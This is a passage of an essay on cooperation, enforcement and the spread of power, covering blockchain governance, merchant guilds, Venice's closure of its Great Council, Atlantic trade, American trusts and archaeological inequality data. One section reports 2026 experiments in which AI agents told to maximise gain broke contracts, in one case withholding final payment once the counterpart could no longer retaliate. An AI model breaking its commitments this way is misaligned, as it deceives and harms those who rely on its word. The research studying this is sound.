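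Builders can leave transactions out of blocks, but they can't spend other people's ether or rewrite a contract, so their power is narrower than a ruler's. After the US Treasury imposed sanctions in August 2022 on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where ether came from, many builders and other intermediaries excluded its transactions. Anton Wahrstätter and colleagues found in *Blockchain Censorship* (2023) that firms intending to comply with the sanctions had a part in making 46% of Ethereum's blocks. The excluded transactions took much longer but usually went through, because other participants still accepted them.

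The delay shows how a government can influence a blockchain through a few companies, and why it matters that some participants stay outside the government's reach. Two builders make nearly all the blocks, so an official may need to persuade only two firms.

### Who can change the rules

Smart contracts sometimes need new rules, and many projects let the holders of a digital token vote on them. Such a project is often called a decentralised autonomous organisation. Holders may decide what fees to charge or how to spend a shared fund, and a program can carry out the result automatically.

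Votes are usually allotted by token rather than by person because it is hard to count people on an anonymous network. One person could open a thousand accounts and vote from each. Allotting votes by token avoids this problem but gives the most votes to whoever owns the most tokens. To give each person one vote, the organisation would need someone to certify that each voter is a different person, and that certifier could decide who gets to vote.

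Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, examined ten major organisations of this kind in 2022 and found that less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power across several of them. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023), by Rainer Feichtinger and colleagues, also found highly concentrated voting rights in a study of 21 organisations. These figures are imprecise because an exchange may hold thousands of customers' tokens in one account, and one person may own several accounts.

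Founders and early investors often receive large shares of tokens at the start, and low turnout makes those shares count for more. If the holders of only 8% of tokens vote, anyone with just over 4% can decide the result. Small holders have little reason to study a proposal when their votes are unlikely to matter, which is the free-riding problem again.

Many organisations let holders delegate their votes to someone who has time to read the proposals. This raises turnout and may improve decisions, but a few popular delegates can end up with most of the votes. Unlike a large owner, a delegate loses those votes if holders withdraw them, but holders who don't follow the debates may never do so.

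People can also hand over votes without meaning to. In 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a blockchain for social media, and fought Steem's users for control of the network. Several large exchanges voted on his side with tokens their customers had deposited. Many users then escaped his control by abandoning Steem and starting a copy called Hive, which excluded Sun's tokens.

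Cheap contracts can let someone borrow control for a few seconds. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency through a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The attacker used it to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency, and passed a proposal to hand over its funds. The project lost about $182 million. The contracts worked as written, and the lenders were repaid.

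Projects can prevent this attack by requiring voters to hold their tokens for some time before a vote. This requirement deliberately adds a cost to a transaction that technology had made almost free. A similar delay may help wherever AI agents could assemble a majority faster than anyone else could respond.

### Whether AI agents keep their contracts

Two experiments from 2026 show how AI agents behave with and without enforcement. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate and carry out contracts for a catering business. A customer paid for pizza, pasta and soup over 11 weeks, and a caterer bought ingredients that could spoil, arrive short or change in price. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played the roles.

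The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts weren't expected to benefit both sides. The agents included an optional clause for problems such as a late or missing dish only when the instructions suggested one. Human courts spend much of their time on disputes over problems that a contract didn't cover, so agents that leave out such clauses will need someone to decide what happens when these problems arise.

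Sajja and colleagues tested whether agents kept their word by giving them ready-made contracts and pairing them with simple programs. One kind of program kept the contract for as long as the agent did. There was no court to enforce the contracts, and the agents had instructions to maximise their own gain. The agents broke the contract with this kind of program in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically received all the food and then withheld the last payment.

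GPT-5.6 Sol had a 90% breach rate, but it kept to the terms in most weeks and broke them when the other side had nothing left to withhold. Its average final score was 366, compared with 344 for a customer program that paid what it owed. Easier contracts didn't make the models more reliable, which suggests that difficulty wasn't the main cause of the breaches.

Two changes to the instructions sharply lowered the breach rate, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. One told the agents to avoid breaking the contract first and to plan ahead so they wouldn't have to. The other told them that they were in a repeated game and might lose future contracts if they cheated. The changes also reduced the agents' gains. Customers' scores fell back towards that of the honest program, and caterers' scores ended up well below it.

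The second instruction only described an institution, since no future contracts were at stake. A company could leave the instruction out and let its agent earn more by cheating. Sajja and colleagues conclude that an economy of AI agents will need real incentives for keeping contracts.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when contracts are enforced in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two copies of the same model each tried to cross a small board of red and blue squares. One player had red chips and the other blue, and each had to pay a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. They could promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract they were free to break the promise.

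Across six models, most of them smaller or older than the ones in the catering experiment, players failed to keep an average of 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. Some players may have failed because they had run out of the right chips.

In one version of the experiment, a model turned the players' agreement into code, and the game moved the chips automatically. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with these contracts, versus 61% without them. When a model instead interpreted the original conversation on each turn, both reached the goal 46% of the time. Players with these looser contracts made fewer other trades, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

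On boards where only one player could finish alone, the coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68%, while the stronger player's score didn't change significantly. This supports the hope that enforceable promises can protect people who have poor alternatives to making a deal.

But contracts over points instead of squares gave the stronger player more room to use its position. Under these contracts, only one player received any points from the other on 39% of the unequal boards. Wyse and colleagues think the models may have failed to see how a stronger player could profit from a contract over squares. If so, weaker players might gain less from those contracts with more capable agents.

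Neither experiment measures how power is distributed in a society. Sajja and colleagues measure gains and compliance, while Wyse and colleagues also measure how unequal the two players' scores are. In the board game, the enforcer was a program that neither player could bribe, capture or switch off. That experiment shows what good enforcement can do once people have it, but not how to get such an enforcer.

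### Checking claims without a central authority

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research, has a programme called Scaling Trust. Obadia (2026) describes its vision of many AI agents instead of a single all-knowing AI. Each agent would hold its owner's private information and could easily find partners, negotiate and verify claims. If agents can check claims for themselves, people have less need for one authority that sees everyone's records.

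Suppose a landlord wants to know that a tenant earns at least $3,000 a month. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that Krier also suggests, could let the tenant's agent prove this without revealing her salary or employer. The landlord wouldn't need a credit agency that keeps files on everyone. He would still have to trust whoever confirmed her income, such as her bank, but different tenants could use different banks.

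A program could hold the tenant's deposit, and an arbitrator both sides chose could decide who should pay for a stained carpet. With many arbitrators to choose from, none would have much power over the housing market. But if the tenant stops paying and refuses to leave, or the landlord locks her out, one of them will have to call the police, because a proof won't get anyone back into the flat.

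## Merchant guilds, Venice, Atlantic trade and American trusts

A foreign merchant in medieval Europe could rarely force a local ruler to return stolen goods, because the armed men nearby usually served that ruler. Still, merchants restrained rulers in several times and places, often by making agreements with each other. How they then used their own power helps test the claim that cooperation keeps power dispersed. So does the experience of American companies in the late nineteenth century, which made agreements mainly to avoid competing.

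### How guild boycotts worked

In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in the English town of Boston accused a local trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants dragged him and five other Flemings from their lodgings, beat them and put them in the stocks. They also robbed the rest of the Flemings. Such attacks kept foreign merchants away, which hurt rulers who wanted to tax them. But once the merchants had arrived, a ruler could save money by neglecting their protection, or take their goods.

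*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that merchant guilds, or associations of traders, solved this problem by making a joint boycott credible. Greif's later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, develops the argument and explains why one merchant's threat to leave was not enough.

Suppose 100 foreign merchants bring goods worth 100,000 coins to a city each year. The city taxes each merchant 100 coins and spends 50 on protecting him, so its profit is 5% of trade. If it leaves one merchant unprotected, it saves 50 coins and he never returns. But when a city already has about as many merchants as its market can use, the others take over nearly all of his business. If total trade falls by only 10 coins a year, the city loses half a coin of profit a year. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, its future losses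 are worth nine times that, or 4.5 coins, which is less than the 50 coins it saves by cheating him.

If all 100 merchants stay away, the city loses 5,000 coins a year, worth 45,000 today. Even a 1% chance of such a boycott costs it 450 coins on average, nine times what it saves by cheating one merchant. With τ as the tax and c as the cost of protection, both as shares of trade, the city does better to keep its promise if:

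c ≤ δ(τ − c)/(1 − δ)

A boycott is hard to maintain, however, because a city with few visiting merchants will offer generous terms to anyone who breaks it. A guild therefore needed a way to make its own members comply. Many guilds had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and a merchant who ignored a boycott could lose his share of that business. Under Flemish rules from 1240, the other merchants would not let an offender sell, lodge or eat with them.

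The best evidence comes from the German merchants in Bruges. In 1280, they and most of the city's other foreign traders moved their business elsewhere in protest at repeated abuses. Bruges agreed to new terms two years later. It then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but kept mistreating the Germans, whose local organisation couldn't control merchants from many scattered towns.

By 1307, the German towns had learned to discipline each other. When Bremen refused to join a boycott of Norway in 1284, the others shut its merchants out of all their trading offices abroad. From 1307 to 1309, the Germans boycotted Bruges on their own, and this time the city kept its word afterwards. Greif identifies the merchants' greater ability to act together as the main change since the earlier boycott of Bruges. The towns later became known as the Hansa, a league that dominated trade in northern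 Europe for generations.

Greif's figures for Genoa are weaker support. After Genoa signed a treaty with the ruler of North Africa in 1161, its trade there rose from less than 500 lire a year to 1,057. Because the treaty cut customs duties only slightly, the increase suggests that security mattered a great deal to merchants. But Greif attributes the ruler's good behaviour to his political alliance with Genoa, so the case doesn't show that a boycott would have protected the merchants.

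### The case against the guilds

Dessí and Ogilvie argue in *Social Capital and Collusion* that guilds mainly existed to enrich their members. Most merchant guilds were local and had little to do with foreign trade. Their own rulers gave them the right to exclude others from trading in their towns in return for money, cheap loans and military help.

This arrangement could suit both sides even if it harmed everyone else. Suppose a town's merchants can earn 1,000 coins a year with a monopoly, but the king doesn't know how much they earn. A tax collector who does know might collect 700 coins, tell the king that trade was poor, and hand over 500. A guild could instead pay the king 700 coins in advance. The king would get 200 more, the merchants would keep 300, and customers would pay monopoly prices. The king and the guild would be colluding, and both would have agreed to it freely.

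Dessí and Ogilvie also dispute that guilds made trade safer. Rival guilds often fought, as the Genoese and Pisans did in Acre in the 1220s. The protection guild members had abroad often came from their home governments. In 1231, for example, the ruler of Ceuta seized Genoese goods, and Genoa sent its fleet to attack him.

Competition between guilds also weakened boycotts. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. During a Hansa boycott of Bruges that began in 1358, smugglers, some of them from Hansa towns, brought goods in, and the Flemish rulers later rewarded merchants from Kampen and Nuremberg for breaking the boycott. A boycott that some merchants break can still work if it does the ruler enough harm. Flanders suffered economically, and Bruges came to terms with the Hansa in 1360.

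Greif's objection to the monopoly theory is that rulers would hardly have helped foreign merchants to organise if guilds had only cost those rulers money. But rulers may have helped because guilds paid them. One way to test these explanations is to check whether merchants were safer in places that promised protection to a guild than in places that promised it to individuals. Dessí and Ogilvie say there is no evidence that they were.

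The two accounts are compatible, though, because a guild could use its power to exclude people for both purposes. The threat of losing a monopoly at home kept members loyal during a boycott abroad, and the same monopoly kept other townspeople poor. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) changes the model so that guilds no longer need to punish members who break a boycott, but still finds that guilds had to be able to restrict membership. If this is right, exclusion mattered even more for protecting merchants than Greif and his co-authors thought.

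Greif says that the Hansa, once it had secured its members' rights, used its strength to crush competing groups of traders. A guild could thus limit a ruler's power over merchants without making his other subjects any freer, and it gained power of its own over anyone it excluded. The fourth premise, that easy coordination lets the many resist the few, fits the merchants' relations with rulers quite well, but the merchants were a small group compared with the rest of the town.

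### A contract for people without money

A Venetian contract let outsiders into the most profitable business of the time. In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, Puga and Trefler (2014) use this contract to explain how Venetian merchants came to limit their ruler's power and how the richest of them later took control.

In August 1199, Zaccaria Stagnario received 300 pounds of Venetian pennies from Giovanni Agadi to trade in Constantinople. Stagnario would keep a quarter of any profit, and Agadi would get back his 300 pounds plus the rest of the profit. If Stagnario doubled the money, Agadi would receive 525 pounds and Stagnario 75. If storms destroyed half the goods, Agadi would lose 150 pounds and Stagnario would earn nothing for his work. With an ordinary loan, Stagnario would have owed the full 300 pounds in either case.

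Venetians called this contract a colleganza. It gave a poor but capable traveller a share in a large venture and a reason to work hard where his investor couldn't watch him. The contract still depended on enforcement. Stagnario promised to pay double from his own property if he broke the terms, and Venice had courts and public officials to support such contracts.

Stagnario's grandfather had been a slave. Within eight years of the voyage, Stagnario held public office in Venetian-ruled Constantinople and was rich enough to finance other travellers' ventures. His trade did not give everyone it affected the same opportunity, since some of those ventures went to Sudak, a centre of the slave trade.

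### How merchants limited the doge

The doge, Venice's ruler, was elected in principle, but before 1032 a few families passed the office among themselves. Trade in the eastern Mediterranean grew after Christian forces reopened the main sea routes in the 960s. Important Venetians signed the doge's documents as a mark of status. The number of signatories rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982, and on average more than half of them came from families that no earlier document mentions.

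In 1032, a silk merchant became doge after leading a revolt. From then on, a doge could no longer appoint his successor and had to follow the decisions of two judges. In 1172, after a failed expedition against Constantinople, a mob killed the doge, and the leading merchants created an elected parliament, the Great Council. Within 20 years, the doge could do very little without the approval of a smaller council that answered to the Great Council.

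Puga and Trefler think trade drove these changes by making enough families rich that they could stand up to the doge together. The timing and the new names on the documents fit this explanation. But the revolt that preceded the 1032 reform began with a dispute over a church appointment, and the 1172 reform followed a military disaster. Trade may explain why merchants were strong enough to use these crises, but not why the crises happened. Rich families came to share power more widely, but poorer citizens lost some of theirs because the Great Council reduced the popular assembly's role in choosing the doge.

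For over a century, new families could still join the rich ones. Puga and Trefler found 162 families on the Great Council in the 1260s, 21 of which held half the seats. By 1293–1296, 47 of those families had lost all their seats, and 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Many of the new families appear in records of overseas trade.

### How the richest families closed the council

Some established families responded to this competition by trying to make their seats permanent. Four attempts failed between 1286 and 1296. In February 1297, the Great Council voted to let recent members return almost automatically while making entry much harder for others. By 1323, only men whose fathers and grandfathers had sat in the council could join. Historians call these changes the Serrata, or closure.

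Puga and Trefler's model explains why the rich waited to close the council to new families, and why they admitted more first. In the model, the council can impose a rule if its members can defeat the people who would revolt against it. Suppose control of the state's weapons makes each member as strong as three outsiders. Suppose also that 15% of the population are rich and sit in the council, 40% are moderately wealthy, and 45% are poor.

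If the council makes its seats hereditary, only the moderately wealthy lose a realistic chance of joining. The members win, with a strength of 45 against 40. If they also reserve foreign trade for themselves, the poor are worse off too, and the members face a combined strength of 85. They therefore invite their strongest opponents to join. Once a quarter of the population belongs to the council, the two sides are tied at 75, which in the model is enough to prevent a successful revolt.

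Venice's Great Council grew from about 415 members to around 950 by 1323, and it admitted 107 families that had held no seats just before the closure. Opponents still tried to break into the council in 1300 and staged an armed uprising in 1310. After the uprising, the authorities created the Council of Ten, a secretive body that later had its own police. *Gaming the Future* predicts that others will combine against an actor who begins to look threatening. In Venice, the ruling group split that opposition by offering some of its potential leaders a share of the gains.

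The restrictions on trade came next. In the 1320s, the state took over the galley convoys that carried silk, spices and other valuable goods, and rented out the ships at auctions open only to nobles, meaning members of the council's families. A law of 1324 forbade merchants from shipping goods worth more than their officially assessed wealth. A man in Stagnario's position could no longer build a fortune by trading in Constantinople with someone else's money.

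Puga and Trefler examined 381 colleganza contracts from 1073 to 1342. They counted people as commoners if no relative sat in the Great Council between 1261 and 1323.

| Period | Surviving contracts | Contracts involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1073–1200 | 65 | 42% |
| 1201–1220 | 63 | 38% |
| 1221–1240 | 79 | 53% |
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% |

No contracts survive from the years between 1261 and 1310, so we can't tell from the table exactly when the decline began. Different notaries may also have served different kinds of customer, so Puga and Trefler checked one priest who worked as a notary both before and after 1324. Commoners took part in 7 of his 44 earlier contracts and in 1 of his 34 later ones. If nothing had changed, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The laws are therefore better evidence of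 exclusion than the contracts from the 1320s alone, although the fall in the commoners' share from about half in the mid-thirteenth century is hard to dismiss.

Historians disagree about what the closure meant. An old tradition, which critics call the myth of Venice, holds that the nobles governed selflessly and that 1297 was not a major break. Some historians attribute the revolts to personal grudges or clan rivalry instead of anger about the closure. The 1324 law also had other purposes, such as preventing tax evasion. And the closure didn't end commoners' business, since they kept trading on less profitable routes.

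The later history of the galleys is harder to reconcile with selfless government. Many noble families took part in the trade at first, but by the 1520s the average galley on the eastern route had just two shareholders. Rich families pooled their money through marriage. In 1506, one merchant told his son, who ran a galley, to agree with the others on a low price for wool in Valencia and a high one in Venice. Cooperation within and between these families was probably closer than ever, but it had become a way to keep other Venetians out of the trade.

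### Atlantic trade and the kings of Europe

After 1500, merchants in several countries grew rich from trade across the Atlantic and around Africa to Asia. *The Rise of Europe* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) argues that this wealth helped them limit royal power in England and the Netherlands, where rulers already faced serious checks. In Spain and Portugal, where monarchs were stronger, the crown kept control of the trade and took much of the profit, so the trade could strengthen the king instead.

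"The Rise of Europe" compares European countries and cities between 1300 and 1850. It treats Britain, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Portugal as the Atlantic traders, uses the size of towns as a sign of prosperity, and scores how far each country's institutions limited its ruler. Since growth could also cause trade, it uses a second measure of each country's opportunity to trade, the length of its Atlantic coast relative to its area.

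A simplified version of their test for political change looks like this, where T is Atlantic trade and L is the strength of the limits on a ruler before 1500:

change in limits = a + bT + c(T × L)

The argument requires c to be positive, meaning that trade strengthened merchants more where rulers already faced stronger limits. If trade strengthened merchants equally everywhere, c would be zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that Atlantic ports grew much faster than other western European cities, including Mediterranean ports, so it is unlikely that ports simply did well everywhere. Robinson (2002), in an earlier version of *The Rise of Europe*, also reported that Atlantic trading countries grew faster if their institutions were less absolutist at the start.

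Saumitra Jha's study of England shows more clearly how trade could change politics. Jha examined the investments of about 500 members of the Long Parliament, which fought King Charles I in the 1640s. Puga and Trefler report his finding that shares in overseas companies let a wider group of people invest in trade and gave them a common interest in limiting the king's control over it. By opening large ventures to more people, as the colleganza had, these shares helped to create a political coalition.

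The main weakness of the comparison between countries is that it includes only five Atlantic traders. Besides the limits on their rulers before 1500, England and the Netherlands differed from Spain and Portugal in many other ways, including religion, geography and the wars they fought. Anyone who scores medieval institutions today also knows which countries later became rich and parliamentary, and this may influence how they read the records.

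In *Progress and Poverty in Early Modern Europe* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen used different data and a different model. He agreed that intercontinental trade contributed to north-western Europe's success, but found that representative government played no major role. His result challenges the claim that political limits caused much of the growth. It does less to weaken the claim that trade strengthened merchants against kings, which could be true even if the merchants' victory did little for the economy.

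Many of the people affected by the trade also had no choice about it. European ships carried away around 12.5 million enslaved Africans, and colonisers took land and labour by force. Merchants in London and Amsterdam gained a say in government partly through wealth from places where people had no such say. Some merchants then ruled others directly. The English East India Company, which began as a group of merchants with a royal monopoly, took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765. Power became more dispersed by a count of seats and rights in Europe alone, but a count that included Africa, the Americas and India would look very different.

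### From American pools to trusts

American railways in the 1870s had trouble keeping prices high because they had to pay for their track even when few trains ran. Suppose a railway spends $6 a ton to repay its debts and maintain the line, and another $4 a ton to carry the freight. If the price falls to $5, the railway loses $5 a ton by running trains, but it would lose $6 by stopping. Competitors in this position can keep cutting prices for a long time before any of them quits.

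Railways tried to prevent such price wars by forming pools, which shared out traffic or revenue. In 1870, for example, three railways between Chicago and Omaha began putting about half their revenue from the route into a common fund and dividing it equally. Of each $100 a railway earned on the route, it ended up with about $67, made up of the $50 it kept and a third of the $50 it paid into the fund. This weakened the temptation to cut prices but did not remove it. Courts generally wouldn't enforce such agreements, and in 1887 Congress banned railway pools.

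Oil refiners moved more quickly from agreements to common ownership. In 1872, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil and several other refiners secretly arranged to pay lower railway rates than their competitors. When oil producers found out, they refused to sell to the refiners involved, and the scheme soon collapsed. But during those same months Standard Oil bought most of its competitors in Cleveland, and the producers' boycott couldn't undo those purchases.

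In 1882, the owners of about 40 oil companies handed their shares to nine trustees, who managed the companies together. This was the first of the famous trusts, and it controlled around 90% of American oil refining. Unlike the members of a pool, a company in the trust couldn't secretly cut its prices or leave when it saw a better opportunity, because the trustees controlled its shares.

### Did banning cartels cause mergers?

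Congress responded to the trusts with the Sherman Act of 1890, which banned agreements in restraint of trade and attempts to monopolise it. At first, the courts applied the act more strictly to agreements between companies than to mergers. In 1895, the Supreme Court refused to undo purchases that had given one company almost all of the country's sugar refining. Two years later, it ruled against a group of railways that had agreed on their rates, and in 1899 it ruled against six makers of iron pipe that had divided up customers. The pipe makers then combined with competitors in a single company.

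*Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* (Bittlingmayer 1984) links these rulings to the mergers that followed. If companies may not agree on prices but may merge, those that want high prices have a reason to merge. A ban on cartels can thus turn a fragile kind of concentration into a lasting one. Companies in a cartel keep their own managements and factories, so any of them can start competing again. After a merger, there is only one company, and someone would have to build a competitor or split one off.

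Other historians have made a broader version of this argument. Bittlingmayer's *Antitrust and Business Activity* notes that Alfred Chandler and Tony Freyer both saw legal attacks on loose alliances as one reason large, professionally managed companies developed in the United States. Freyer contrasted the United States with Great Britain, where the law was more tolerant of such alliances.

From 1895 to 1904, over 1,800 American firms disappeared into large mergers, according to estimates that Ahumada (2026) cites, and these firms may have had as much as half the country's manufacturing capacity. Lamoreaux, in *The Great Merger Movement*, counts more than 150 of these mergers, including over 60 in 1899 alone, compared with only a handful before 1895.

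Lamoreaux gives more weight to economic conditions than to the courts. Manufacturers had borrowed heavily to build large new factories, and a severe depression began in 1893. They faced the same problem as the railways, and when their attempts to agree on prices failed, many merged. In her view, neither technology nor the size of the market made the mergers inevitable.

The timing doesn't settle which cause mattered more. The most important rulings against cartels came from 1897 to 1899, when mergers were increasing rapidly, but the economy and the stock market were also recovering, which made mergers easier to finance. High tariffs may also have encouraged mergers, because a merged company can raise prices more easily if foreign competitors can't sell cheaply. Ahumada examines this possibility. More than half a century later, Nelson (1959) wrote in *The First Merger Wave* that none of the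 many explanations had won general acceptance. The legal explanation also can't account for Standard Oil's trust, which existed before the Sherman Act.

### What became of the mergers

Many of the new companies dominated their industries at first. Share prices examined in *Are mega-mergers anticompetitive?* (Banerjee and Eckard, 1998) show that investors expected them to be profitable. The merging firms rose in value by 12% to 18%, while their competitors lost value.

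The losses are surprising if the mergers simply raised prices, because competitors could then have raised their own prices and earned more. Investors may have expected the merged companies to produce more cheaply, which would be good for customers, or to use their size to drive others out of business, which would be bad for customers. Share prices alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, and they reflect only what investors expected.

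Most of these expectations proved too optimistic. Lamoreaux found that most of the merged companies were less efficient than the new competitors that appeared almost immediately, and that the merged companies soon lost their dominance. This strongly supports the idea that free entry can disperse economic power even after a large merger. But free entry offered less protection where a company controlled something newcomers needed, such as the best ore or the only pipeline.

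The courts also became less tolerant of mergers. President Theodore Roosevelt's government challenged a company that combined two large competing railways, and in 1904 the Supreme Court ruled against the company by one vote. In 1911, the Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil. By then, Standard's share of refining had fallen from about 90% to less than two thirds as others developed new oil fields, so the break-up added to a decline that competition had started.

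Companies kept looking for gaps in the rules. A 1914 law restricted mergers in which one company bought another's shares, but not those in which it bought the factories directly. Congress closed this gap in 1950. Enforcement against cartels was also uneven. Bittlingmayer (2002) points out in *The Antitrust Emperor's Clothes* that the Supreme Court abandoned its strict rule on price-fixing in 1933, months before a new law encouraged companies in the same industry to make agreements.

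### Four conditions compared

These cases differ in who held power at the start, whether newcomers could enter, who controlled enforcement, and whether size gave an advantage.

| Case | Power at the start | Entry for newcomers | Control of enforcement | Advantage of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant guilds | Rulers, but merchants could leave | Restricted by the guilds | Guilds over members, rulers over towns | Larger groups could hurt a ruler more |
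| Venice before 1297 | The doge, then a growing group of merchants | Open to capable traders | A council that new families could join | Limited, since investors could fund travellers |
| Venice after 1323 | The richest families | Closed in politics and the best trade | The same families | Large, because a galley's cargo was so valuable |
| England and the Netherlands | Rulers under existing limits | Wide for investors, despite company monopolies | Institutions that merchants could influence | Large, but shares spread the cost |
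| Spain and Portugal | Strong monarchs | Controlled by the crown | The crown | Large, and mostly useful to the crown |
| American industry | Many firms, a few of them very large | Open in most industries | Courts and a government that no firm owned | Often smaller than investors expected |

Control of enforcement best explains why Venice's rich families stayed in power for centuries while most American mergers lost market share within years. Both groups wanted to keep competitors out. The Venetians could pass a law against them and send the Council of Ten after anyone who rebelled. An American company could cut its prices or buy its competitors, but it couldn't forbid a new one to build a factory. If the merged companies had written the laws on who could enter their industries, they might have lasted much longer.

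Venice was open to newcomers for over two centuries, but their success gave the established families a reason to exclude them. By then, the richest merchants controlled the council that made the rules. An open society may therefore be most at risk once trade has enriched a group strong enough to close it, even if the number of contracts is still rising.

The Atlantic trade suggests that how power was divided at the start also mattered. Merchants gained most where the king already had to bargain with them, and much less where he could license the trade himself. This supports the modest version of the claim, that cooperation helps a world with several powers stay that way.

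Size predicted the outcome less reliably. It helped the Hansa restrain Bruges and a few Venetian families dominate the galleys, but it didn't save most American mergers. The form of the contract didn't decide the outcome either. Venetians used the same contract, the colleganza, before and after 1324. In the earlier period it helped the grandson of a slave reach public office, but later almost everyone who used it already belonged to a ruling family.

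## What comparisons across many societies show

Someone who tests an idea on a few cases, such as Venice and Standard Oil, may have chosen them because they fit it. Comparing dozens or hundreds of societies reduces this risk, but it requires a measure that works for all of them. Most towns of 3000 BC have no written records of who held power, so archaeologists use physical remains, above all the foundations of houses.

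### Floor space as a sign of wealth

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a group divides something. For houses, it is the average difference in size between two houses in a settlement, divided by twice the average size:

G = average difference between two houses / (2 × average house size)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all the houses are the same size and 1 if one household has all the floor space. Suppose a village has four houses of 40 square metres and one of 140, so the average is 60. Of the ten possible pairs, four include the large house and differ by 100, while the other six don't differ. The average difference is 40, and dividing it by twice the average size, 120, gives a Gini of about 0.33.

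Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, calculated this figure for 1,173 sites with 47,019 homes, spanning more than 10,000 years. They dated each site by how long farming had been common in its region.

| Time since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet common | 121 | 0.22 |
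| Up to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| Over 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

Individual sites differ far more than these averages do. The Greek town of Halieis had a Gini of 0.10, while Babylon and Knossos were above 0.75. The averages also cover different mixes of places. Sites in the Americas make up 41% of the sample, but the last row includes none of them.

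The sample includes many sites in Europe, Japan and North America but few in the tropics, because archaeologists contributed the data they could get. Herders who moved with their animals left few houses to measure, and slaves' quarters are hard to find. House size also probably understates differences in wealth.

A large house is better evidence of wealth than of power, since a rich merchant may have no say in how his city is run and a priest who commands thousands may live in a small room. So the figures are most useful for testing the third premise, that voluntary trades spread gains widely.

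### Crowded land and weaker bargaining positions

The large increase in inequality came more than a thousand years after farming began, so farming alone didn't cause it. Kohler and colleagues found that two conditions accompanied the increase in most regions. The first was a hierarchy of settlements, with larger towns above villages. The largest settlements had Gini coefficients about 0.10 higher than the smallest. The second was a shortage of good land, which they inferred from terraces, irrigation and drainage.

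Scarce land can increase inequality through deals that both sides accept. Kohler and colleagues mention a model by Dow and Reed in which a few families claim the best land and let others farm it, paying them only what they could earn on poorer land that is still open to everyone. If a family can produce 100 sacks of grain a year on good land and 60 on open land, the landowner has to offer 60 sacks and keeps 40. If newcomers crowd the open land until a family there gets only 30, he can offer 30 and keep 70. The workers still accept because they would earn no more by leaving.

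Another comparison also suggests that it matters whether people can leave. *The Origins of States* describes work by Schönholzer and François on early farming regions with similar soils and histories. It reports that where mountains, desert or sea made it hard to move away, as on the Kachi Plain in what is now Pakistan, trade, irrigation, organised conflict and inequality soon followed farming. On the wetter middle Ganges, where people could more easily move away, these developments took another 3,000 years. Cooperation thus grew alongside conflict, and neither kept inequality down.

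Larger networks may also have weakened customs that had kept people equal. In a small village, a family that hoards food has to face neighbours who once shared theirs. Kohler and colleagues think that moving to larger settlements broke many of these ties. They call this the most important change in human networks before the invention of writing, at least for inequality. People had more contacts than before, and the gap between the largest and smallest houses was growing. But some of the goods flowing into the towns were taxes and tribute, so not all of the new contact was voluntary.

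Horse riding was associated with greater inequality between houses, while iron smelting was generally associated with less. One possible reason is that iron tools helped poorer farmers produce more. Another is that iron weapons were cheaper than bronze ones, so rulers could arm many more men, who could then demand more in return. The explanation about weapons would fit the first premise, that power depends on cooperation people can withhold. In the first 1,500 years of farming, however, iron was associated with greater inequality, perhaps because few people had it yet.

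### When governments limited inequality

*Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* (Feinman, Quequezana, Green and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection of houses to test the common belief that large societies are bound to be unequal. Across all the sites, the number of levels in a society's political hierarchy accounted for only 16% of the variation in Gini coefficients. Population was also only weakly linked to inequality. The highest level of inequality rose as societies grew, but many large societies stayed well below it.

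Specialists also scored each society's economy, leadership and architecture as more autocratic, with power in few hands, or more collective, with power shared. Among societies with at least three political levels, 29 had a collectively governed main settlement. Only two of these settlements, Xochicalco and Tenochtitlan in Mexico, were more unequal than expected for an autocratic main settlement with the same number of levels. Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley were all less unequal than that.

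The results for government are less consistent than those for land and settlement size. In the analysis by Kohler and colleagues, centralised government was associated with more inequality in Europe. It was associated with somewhat less in the Americas, and also worldwide in the first 1,500 years of farming. The two studies would be consistent if centralisation mattered mainly in large hierarchies, where a ruler had more to take. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* reports that fortified sites tended to be more unequal where government was less collective, but it uses the same database, so it can't confirm the pattern independently.

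Long-distance trade doesn't appear to have made societies more equal by itself. Kanesh, in what is now Turkey, relied heavily on it, yet had a Gini coefficient above 0.70 and scored near the top of Feinman and colleagues' scale for autocratic power in a large hierarchy. They suggest that metals, herds and control of trade routes helped rulers grow rich without much labour from their subjects, but only where institutions let rulers keep the proceeds.

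### Rulers who lived on taxes

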